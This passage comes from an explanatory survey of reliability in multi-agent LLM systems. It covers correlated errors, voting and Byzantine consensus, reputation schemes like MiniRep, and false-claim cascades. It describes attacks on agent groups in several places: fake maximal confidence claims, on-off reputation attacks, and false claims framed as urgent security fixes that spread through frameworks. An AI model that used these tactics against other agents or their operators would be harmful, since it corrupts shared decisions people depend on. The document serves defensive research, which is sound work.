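Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation may also agree without influencing each other. Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together and started them all at once. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also failed in similar ways.

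The same tendency that produces a harmless duplicated title can also overload a shared resource. When agents had to send jobs through a system with limited capacity, many of them set up programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a pricing game, sellers with identical costs matched each other's prices to the penny even when they could communicate only through their public listings.

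Better models don't automatically solve this. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studies a game in which agents choose one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. In a game with 11 agents, if the strongest ones all run on the same model and always choose the same side, they can still win when there are three of them, but when there are six they are always the majority and lose.

Testing a few copies of a model may not reveal what a large population will do. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes experiments in which pairs of agents earned a reward for picking the same word. Some populations settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. Larger groups settled more predictably, but the size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

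Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, mixing different agents weakened the growth of shared biases.

### Do agents lack courts and reputations?

Anthropic argues that people avoid both gullibility and stubbornness because their institutions make trust conditional. A court gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but protects a lone witness from being shouted down, and people risk their reputations when they lie. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

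This claim is too strong if taken literally, because the ERC-8004 registries already hold ratings of agents and some markets pay an evaluator agent to judge other agents' work. But a reputation is hardly worth protecting if anyone can inflate it for a few cents.

Better institutions may not be enough. The trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested helped against an ordinary attacker, but buyers in Erlei and Meub's market kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them. In the scout test, too, the listener dealt with the same four scouts throughout and could have tracked who had lied, but the weaker models made poor use of this opportunity. Anthropic concludes that models understand that sources have incentives but are not disposed to act on that understanding without prompting.

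Mythos 5 did best in both tests without a court or a shared reputation system, so a more capable model can be both less gullible and more open to a lone witness. Anthropic didn't test whether adding such an institution would help the weaker models in both ways.

Reputation would do little for an agent that alone knows the decisive fact. If it is new, it has no record, and a group that weights opinions by past accuracy will give it less attention than its established colleagues. A procedural rule might help more. The agents choosing a flight could each list what they know before any of them states a preference, then ask the airline to confirm any fact that would change the decision.

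## Voting when some agents collude

Once agents have shared what they know, they still need a way to settle on one answer, and most groups vote. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a fare is genuine, and each makes its mistakes independently of the others. The majority is then right about 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If eleven agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, generalizes this result. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches zero. For example, when five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only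 32% of the time.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Agents that read the same web pages or run on the same model don't make their mistakes independently. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions. If *n* agents are each right with probability *p*, the share of correct votes has a variance of

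*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*,

a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why adding agents stops helping. For independent agents the variance is just *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. So *n* correlated agents vary as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count for 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A million would count for just under 2, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

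This effective number doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. Suppose agents that are each right 70% of the time give one shared answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. Their correlation is 0.5. The majority is right 77% of the time in a group of five such agents, and 85% of the time in a very large group. Under the model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), where the agents' chance of success varies from question to question, a very large group with the same accuracy and correlation would reach only about 73%.

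Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem on a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

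Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed about these items. Giving extra weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Across Kohli's tests, the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

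Correlations can be even higher. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Although the models came from three different companies, their three votes were worth only 1.03 independent votes.

### Clone groups and shared mistakes

A clone group, a set of agents that run on the same underlying model, can undermine a vote without any attacker. Suppose a panel of five contains three clones that always agree and two agents on other models, and every agent is right 70% of the time. The clones always form the majority, so the panel is also right 70% of the time. Removing two of the clones would raise the panel's accuracy to 78%, because the three remaining votes would be independent.

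Choosing different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the answer is

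*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ × √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)].

Two independent models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure rises to 4.2%. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. A correlation of 0.26 would lower the figure from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it more, to 2.9%.

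Their measurements on 15 open-weight models support this. They used small classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Mixing model families lowered shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A panel's designer should therefore probably prioritize the models' accuracy over their diversity.

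Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The designer asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

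### Agreeing when some members lie

So far, every agent has sent everyone the same vote. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way at all, including telling different peers different things. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out around 1980 how many such agents a group can tolerate. If members can't sign their messages, fewer than a third of them may be Byzantine. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the limit as

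*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1,

where *N* is the size of the group and *B* the number of Byzantine agents.

For example, suppose P1 has to announce a decision to P2 and P3, and one of the three is Byzantine. P1 tells P2 to approve the booking, but when P2 asks P3 what P1 said, P3 replies that P1 said to reject it. P2 can't tell whether P3 is lying or P1 told them different things. Since P3 might be the liar, P2 must follow P1 and approve. But if P1 is the liar, P3 is in the same position and follows P1's instruction to reject, so the two honest agents disagree.

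Adding a fourth member, P4, solves the problem. P2, P3 and P4 tell one another what P1 said, and each follows the majority of the three reports it now has. If P1 is honest, a single liar among the others is outvoted. If P1 is the liar, the other three pass on its messages accurately, so they all see the same three reports and make the same choice.

Larger groups need more rounds of messages, at least *B* + 1. According to Anand and Pappas, they also need enough links that splitting the network would require removing more than 2*B* agents. Removing the hub splits a star network, so a star can't guarantee agreement if even one member is Byzantine.

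Signatures relax the limit, because P3 can no longer misquote P1. If P1 signs two contradictory decisions, P2 and P3 can compare them and ignore both. Honest members can then agree on what P1 announced, no matter how many of the others are Byzantine. But when every member has its own vote, the honest members must still outnumber the Byzantine members, who could otherwise outvote them.

The protocols guarantee that honest members reach the same answer, but not that the answer is true. If all four have read the same outdated web page, they will agree on a fare of €280 when the airline charges €340. Clone groups also make the limit easier to exceed. A panel of ten can tolerate three Byzantine agents, but if four members run on one model and a planted instruction hijacks that model, all four can fail at once.

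### Do language models reach agreement at all?

The classical limit applies to agents that follow a suitable protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement just by talking. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice to the others, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

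Without any attacker, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, lowered their success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. The attackers mostly prevented the group from finishing and seldom got it to accept an invalid result. In the booking example, such an attacker could stop the traveller from getting any ticket, which might suit a competing airline.

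These failures come from leaving the procedure to the models. Every agent saw the same proposals, because the attackers had to send every peer the same message. If each agent had adopted the median of the first round's proposals, they would all have had the same number after that round.

Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added attackers that pushed the numbers up or down. The groups often failed even when the attackers made up far less than a third. They agreed almost every time once the researchers removed the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before showing the rest to each agent. With one attacker, for example, the proposals 20, 22, 23, 25 and 50 would become 22, 23 and 25.

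The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of attackers. In one test with no attackers, it removed six proposals from each end, and the share of trials that reached agreement rose from 60% to 100%. But the attackers in these experiments favored extreme values and had no information about the filter. It would not have removed an attacker's proposal of 24. The filter also works only on numbers, because it has to sort the proposals, and most answers that agents give aren't numbers.

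### Confidence that an attacker can fake

When agents give written answers, the group needs another way to decide which ones to discard. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. If two agents answer 1 with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers 2 with a confidence of 0.8, the group chooses 2.

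Zheng and colleagues report that this worked in groups of seven with six malicious agents, far beyond the classical limit. In their best version, a classifier estimated confidence from a model's internal activity. Only one of the seven agents was right at first, but in a fully connected group all seven ended with the right answer on every question.

The result doesn't contradict the classical limit, because a Byzantine agent could fake its confidence. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, and chose ones that strong models could answer and weak ones couldn't. In their pilot study of school mathematics, the average agent was right between 63% and 71% of the time before any discussion, even when six of the seven agents were "malicious", so most of the malicious agents must have been giving correct answers. The classifier is useful for an operator that runs all the models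 itself, but strangers in an open market are unlikely to let anyone read their agents' internal activity.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness by having attackers claim a confidence of 1.0. In fully connected groups of seven agents with one attacker, average accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 61.9% to zero.

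Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, which the conference ICML lists, ignores what agents say about their own reliability. In each round, every agent does the following:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer, and its own, from 0 to 1.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It rewrites its answer using those that remain.

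Suppose P1 scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If *F* is 1, P1 discards only the answer it scored 0.3. If *F* is 3, it discards the answers it scored 0.6 and 0.3 but keeps the one it scored 0.9, which is higher than its own.

The network needs enough links to keep information flowing after these deletions. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside that group. This prevents the network from splitting into isolated groups, but an agent that scores answers badly can still keep a wrong answer and discard a right one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can get stuck this way. Clones may share the error and approve it for one another.

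The table shows the accuracy of the strongest honest agents before and after the exchange, in fully connected groups where attackers faked their confidence.

| Strong agents and test | Attackers among seven agents | Before | After, stated confidence | After, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 1 | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
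| GPT-5.6-sol, HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus protects agents better than stated confidence does. But in the last two rows, the strong agents would have done better by ignoring the others. Weaker agents gained more, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. The method also requires seven agents to make 91 model calls over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

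### Giving reliable agents more votes

Self-Anchored Consensus judges every answer afresh and keeps no record of who was right before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, take the opposite approach. Each agent starts with a score of, say, 0.5, which determines the weight of its answer. After each question the score becomes

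old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The reward runs from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one, and η controls the speed of learning. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced the group's answer. With η at 0.1, the score of an agent responsible for half of a completely wrong answer would drop from 0.5 to 0.475.

When agents don't communicate, the researchers can calculate each agent's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds an agent's answer to every possible subset of the others' answers and averages the change in reward. When agents do communicate, every subset would need a new discussion, so a language model estimates the contributions from the conversation instead.

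In groups of two honest agents and three attackers, the coordinator was usually more accurate with credibility scores than without them. For Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%. Yet plain majority voting did better than credibility scoring on those mathematics questions, even though most agents were attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that attackers sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, and suspect that the judge made mistakes when assigning credit for mathematical reasoning.

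The judge was a stronger model than the agents, and replacing it with a weak one cut the best mathematics result by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge is good enough to score the agents, it may be better to let it answer the question itself.

### MiniRep

Credibility scores change only after the group has answered, so a trusted agent can still do damage the first time it lies. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer.

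They illustrate the danger with a problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Ten agents must find the centre of the circle

*x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9.

Completing the squares gives (*x* − 3)² + (*y* + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). Seven honest agents answer correctly. Three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1), and they win the vote if their combined weight exceeds that of the other seven.

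Each malicious agent then needs more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one. If the weights were plain beta scores and the attackers scored 0.98, the honest agents would have to score below 0.42. If the scores were squared, as Abedini and colleagues did with accuracy, the attackers could beat honest agents who scored 0.64. So the example depends on a system that strongly favours its best-rated members.

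**Checking the current answer.** MiniRep estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the other answers and from the opinion of a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. Agreement within a clone group counts as one source. A separate classifier looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees. MiniRep then multiplies the weight from the agent's record by

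exp[3(*q* − *m*) − 8*r*],

where *q* is the answer's quality, *m* the median quality and *r* the estimated risk. If (3, 1) scores 0.2 and the median is 0.8, the quality term alone cuts each attacker's weight by 83%. An attacker with a weight of 1 would keep 0.17, so the three together would have 0.5, while seven honest agents with 0.4 each would have 2.8. An answer that MiniRep flags as malicious loses practically all its weight.

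**Limiting clones.** A group of *m* clones can have at most

1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1)

times the weight of its heaviest member. Three equal clones therefore count for 1.11 votes, which is what the formula for correlated voters gives if ρ is about 0.85. A hundred clones count for 2.35. MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents to vote, and tries to include at least three clone groups and at most three members of any one group.

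**Updating the record.** After the vote, MiniRep updates each agent's long-term and recent quality scores. The recent score falls faster than it rises. A flagged agent loses most of its influence for at least the next three tasks. The marks against it fade gradually as it gives acceptable answers, and they fade faster after several in a row.

The record is based on the same quality estimates as the vote, not on the correct answer, so a mistake that most agents and the small model share can improve the records of the agents that made it. If only one agent has the right answer, it could be outvoted and lose some of its reputation.

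### What MiniRep was tested against

Zhang and colleagues drew their attacks from earlier work on reputation systems and from software testing, where engineers insert small faults to see whether a test catches them. The seven attacks are:

- all attackers give the same random wrong answer;
- they search for the wrong answer most likely to change the result;
- they give different responses that support the same wrong conclusion;
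- they behave well for 30 tasks and then attack on every task (an on-off attack);
- they behave well for 30 tasks and then take turns, so that only some attack at a time;
- an attacker changes one arithmetic operation in an honest answer;
- an attacker changes one number or boundary in an honest answer.

The researchers combined these with four mixtures of strong and weak models and four choices of which three agents to corrupt, making 112 attack conditions. Each covered 100 tasks in mathematics, programming or recognising emotions in text. The table gives average scores as percentages. "Partial credit" means an answer with some of the right emotions earns part of a point.

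| Task | Attackers | Equal votes | Beta score | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | No | 59.25 | 55.25 | 56.00 | 66.75 |
| | Yes | 43.75 | 54.37 | 42.01 | 61.95 |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro) | No | 79.50 | 76.75 | 76.50 | 77.75 |
| | Yes | 51.75 | 73.87 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotions (GoEmotions), partial credit | No | 36.42 | 35.89 | 35.32 | 34.42 |
| | Yes | 27.89 | 34.87 | 28.53 | 33.94 |

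On MATH, MiniRep scored 61.95% under attack, against 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives, and it beat all seven in 84 of the 112 conditions. It lost this advantage when all the agents were weak, averaging 35.71% against 36.04% for the beta score. In programming, it led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points. In emotion recognition under attack, it had the best score when an answer had to get every label right (21.16%, against 19.59% for the beta score), but not when partly correct answers earned credit.

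These results don't show how much reputation helps, because MiniRep also checks each answer before the vote, while the other reputation systems use only past performance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test MiniRep without its trained checkers, or the checkers without the reputation record. On MATH, the small model gave low marks to about 98% of the attackers' answers, so it may account for much of the gain. It also gave low marks to about 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong. The version of EigenTrust they tested is also unusual, because every agent receives the same feedback instead of rating the others from its own experience.

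The agents also never debated. The researchers collected one answer from each agent and applied every voting method to the same answers. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out attackers that persuade honest agents to change their answers before the vote.

MiniRep also requires information about which agents are clones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a registry could supply it. That is reasonable in a company that runs its own agents, but in an open market, an attacker could evade the limit on clones by registering ten copies of one model under ten different model names. Looking for agents that make the same mistakes might expose some of these copies, but it would also flag honest models from different companies whose errors happen to coincide.

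### When equal votes are better

On MATH without attackers, equal votes beat every system that relied only on past performance, partly because those systems usually let only seven of the ten agents vote. Seven agents chosen at random and given equal votes scored 56.25%, so discarding three votes accounts for three points of the loss. The beta score did only one point worse than random choice.

Weighting by reputation can also give too much power to an agent that was merely lucky. In the table's example, five agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, and one has a much better record than the others. The table shows how often the group is right if that agent has one vote, has three votes, or decides alone.

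| The agent with the best record | One vote | Three votes | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is right 90% of the time, others 60% | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| Was lucky, and all five are right 70% of the time | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Always lies, others are right 70% of the time | 65% | 24% | 0% |

If an agent's track record reflects real ability, giving it three votes captures nearly all the benefit of letting it decide alone. But even three votes make the group perform worse than it would under equal voting if the record was luck, and much worse if the agent built the record in order to betray the group.

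Reputation weights therefore make the most sense when agents differ widely in ability, their records are long and cover the same kind of task, and someone other than the voters has checked the results. The three members of the booking panel should have equal votes because they run on similar models and have only a few past bookings to compare.

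## How an error grows as agents reuse each other's work

When the booking panel votes, all three members may be relying on an honest mistake that another agent made much earlier.

### One outdated fare

Suppose the price checker C reads an old copy of the airline's website and reports a fare of €280, when the fare is now €340. The mistake then spreads in four stages:

1. **C states it.** C tells the flight-search agent F that the fare is €280.
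2. **F reuses it.** F recommends this flight over a rival at €300, and writes "fare €280" in a trip file that all the agents can read. It doesn't record where the number came from.
3. **C cites it back.** The travel agent T asks C to double-check the fare. C finds €280 in the trip file and replies that the file confirms it.
4. **The panel treats it as agreed.** P1 sees a report, a file and a confirmation that all give the same fare, and approves the booking. P2 and P3 see no reason to reopen the question.

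The panel seems to have three pieces of evidence, but they all come from one look at an old web page.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its symptom. Most often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Agents usually accepted an invented fact within a few turns, but carried a misread observation further before it caused visible trouble. In Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it.

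### Ten steps that are each 95% reliable

The simplest estimate of how errors add up assumes that a job has ten steps, that each succeeds 95% of the time, and that nobody ever corrects a mistake. If the steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

To get the job right 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This estimate is too pessimistic if later agents repair some of the faulty work they receive. Let *w* be the chance that the work is wrong before a step, *e* the chance that the step spoils correct work, and *c* the chance that it repairs faulty work. After the step,

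new *w* = (1 − *c*)*w* + *e*(1 − *w*).

With *e* at 0.05 and no repairs, this gives the same 60% success after ten steps. If each agent repairs 30% of the faulty work it receives, success rises to 86%.

But the estimate can also be too optimistic, because it follows one piece of work along one path. When agents share their work, an error can reach many agents that made no mistakes of their own. Each agent that repeats the error makes it look better supported, so *c* may fall when the group most needs a correction.

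### The threshold for spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted it, β the chance per round that a message from one adopter persuades a reader, and δ the chance per round that an adopter drops the claim. In each round,

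new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ)].

The product runs over all the agents whose messages agent *i* reads, so the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them persuades it. If β is 0.1 and agent *i* reads messages from three agents that have all adopted the claim, that chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

While few agents have adopted the claim, the bracket is roughly β times the sum of the *s*ⱼ. Whether the claim spreads then depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the number of colleagues an agent hears from, with extra weight for well-connected ones. To find it, we give each agent a number, then replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it hears from. For some patterns of numbers, this multiplies every number by the same factor, and the largest such factor is the largest eigenvalue.

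If ten agents all hear one another and each starts with 1, each receives a total of 9 from the others, so the eigenvalue is 9. In a star, if the hub starts with 3 and the other nine agents start with 1, the hub receives 9 and the others receive 3. Every number has tripled, so the eigenvalue is 3. In a two-way line, the agents at the ends hear one neighbour and the rest hear two, and the eigenvalue is about 1.9.

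An error grows from a small start if

β × largest eigenvalue > δ.

In the long run, each round multiplies the expected number of adopters by about 1 − δ + β × the eigenvalue, where β is the adoption rate and δ is the correction rate, as long as there are few adopters. The table uses β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4.

| Ten agents | Largest eigenvalue | β × eigenvalue | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
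| All linked | 9 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Star | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Two-way line | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

Only the fully linked group exceeds the threshold. According to the full formula, the claim would keep spreading there until each agent had about a 47% chance of relying on it at any moment. To stop the spread without removing links, the designer would have to cut β below about 0.044 or raise δ above 0.9.

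### What the threshold leaves out

The growth factor describes the long run, but many jobs are short. If the hub of the star starts with the false claim, the expected number of adopters first rises from 1 to 1.5, because the nine other agents each have a 10% chance of adopting it and the hub has a 60% chance of keeping it. The number then shrinks, but the agents may already have bought the ticket.

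The formula also uses averages, so it leaves out random variation. In the fully linked group, there is a 15% chance that the first agent drops the claim in the first round before any other agent adopts it, ending its spread.

The threshold model treats each message as a separate attempt to persuade, but agents that run on the same underlying model tend to accept the same mistakes. It also keeps β and δ constant, although a claim that everyone repeats is probably harder to correct. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a theoretical heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

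### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building groups of agents. They set up LangChain and MetaGPT as pipelines, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as groups in which everyone reads the same conversation. In each, they gave one agent an outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents relied on the notice.

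In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the false notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. The groups included reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop the spread. The researchers had put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which a model has little reason to question. The experiment therefore measures how far an error spreads once one agent is committed to it, but gives little evidence of how often such errors arise.

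In the two star networks, all the agents adopted the notice when the hub received it first. When an ordinary worker received it first, only 15.9% of agents adopted it in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. An honestly mistaken hub can therefore do as much harm as the stubborn hubs that dominated group discussions.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much contaminated work had built up before a correction arrived. There were 1.0 rounds of it when the correction came at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth, and 3.9 at the sixth. There will almost always be more to undo when a correction comes later, so these figures don't show that the agents resisted being corrected.

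The researchers then inserted false claims through ordinary messages, as an outside attacker could. The claims rarely reached the final product when they were stated plainly. When they were presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, they reached the final product in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% of runs in CrewAI. The wording raised β while the links stayed the same.

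CrewAI and LangGraph have the same star shape and the same eigenvalue, but the false claims succeeded about twice as often in LangGraph, so a designer can't judge a system's safety from its network diagram alone.

### Tracing each claim to its source

To stop false claims from spreading, Xie and colleagues built a program that reads every message before it reaches the next agent. It keeps a record of each claim's provenance, including who made it and which other claims support it. For each message, the program does the following:

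1. It splits the message into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, rejects claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain.
3. It deals with the uncertain claims according to its setting. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced one checks those from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all against outside evidence.
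4. If it has rejected any claim, it returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a new version.

The €280 fare in the booking would stay uncertain no matter how many agents repeated it, because repetition doesn't confirm a claim. The program would have to find outside evidence for the fare, but it would still approve the mistake if it consulted the same outdated copy of the website.

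The table shows how often each defence kept the false claim out of the result.

| Defence | Attacks contained | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Claim tracing, fast | 89% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 179 s | 30,947 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 215 s | 56,314 |

Xie and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 0.32 to over 0.89, but the 0.32 baseline is self-review, which is already a defence. In a separate test with no defence, only about 2% of runs stayed clean.

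Detecting false claims barely helped unless the program also blocked them. With the strict setting and no blocking, only 3% of runs stayed clean. Blocking whole messages instead of single claims kept 40% of runs clean and discarded useful information.

The defence was less reliable in LangGraph, where even the strict setting contained only 45% of attacks that presented a false claim as a security fix during general-knowledge tasks.

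The researchers also fitted their spread model to some of the defended groups. In LangGraph, the strict setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents that adopted the claim fell from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero, so the claim was still slightly above the threshold. It spread too slowly to get far during the test, but it would have more time to spread in a longer job.

### How many links a group can afford

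Removing links between agents can also slow an error, but those links carry the evidence agents need to get the answer right. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a group can have enough links to be accurate but too few for errors to spread. Their model distinguishes between agents that have only received a false claim, those that repeat it, and those that have rejected it.

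In the paper's example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right alone. An agent must hear from at least 16 others to be right 90% of the time by majority vote. Before a mistaken agent corrects itself, it sends the false claim along each of its links 0.12 times on average. The safe number of links then depends on how readily agents accept what they receive.

| Chance of accepting a false claim received | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours at which errors spread | Workable range |
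|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | Never | 16–31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | 16–24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 13 | None |

The accuracy requirement assumes agents make mistakes independently. Correlated errors would raise the number of neighbours needed and could make 90% accuracy unreachable, so real groups probably have a narrower range or none.

The result also depends on whether a new link weakens the sender's existing ones. It does if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, and the threshold then no longer depends on how many neighbours each agent has. Most groups of language models are probably closer to the example in the table, since every model that reads a shared conversation gets the whole message.

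Niu and colleagues tested the threshold in 21,000 simulated cascades. Errors should grow when the spreading rate divided by the correction rate is above 1. The error reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 5% of runs when this ratio was 0.64, and in 20% of runs when it was 1.20. Passing the threshold therefore makes a large cascade more likely, but most errors just above it still die out.

They also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on invented yes-or-no questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and a false report from a neighbour was labelled 0.80. As the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five, the average number of them that immediately accepted the error rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67.

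In all three networks, a third of the neighbours that received the error accepted it. This share came from the test's design. The agents followed the labels in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents with sources rated below 0.80 accepted the false report. The test confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it can't show how readily agents believe a claim without a label.

On 12 of the questions, the researchers followed the error until it stopped spreading. It reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four. A fifth neighbour made no difference, because the error had already reached every agent that would accept it.

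### Why a one-way pipeline needs separate treatment

The false notice reached 89% of the agents in LangChain, a one-way pipeline, although the threshold predicts that no error can grow in such a pipeline, however easily the agents believe it. The prediction follows from the largest eigenvalue, which is zero because each agent hears only from those before it. If you repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it hears from, the first agent gets 0 in the first round because it hears from nobody. The second gets 0 in the next round, and after ten rounds all ten have 0.

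The threshold shows whether an error can keep itself going. In a one-way pipeline, where no claim returns to the agent that made it, an error only has to last until the final agent delivers the result. If each of nine handoffs preserves an error 95% of the time, an error by the first agent reaches the end 63% of the time. If each handoff preserves it half the time, that figure falls to 0.2%.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of calculation in a method called REPA. They run a group of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an added error. A language model then scores how far each agent's inputs and outputs differ between the two runs, and REPA uses these scores to estimate how strongly each agent reacts to a change in its input.

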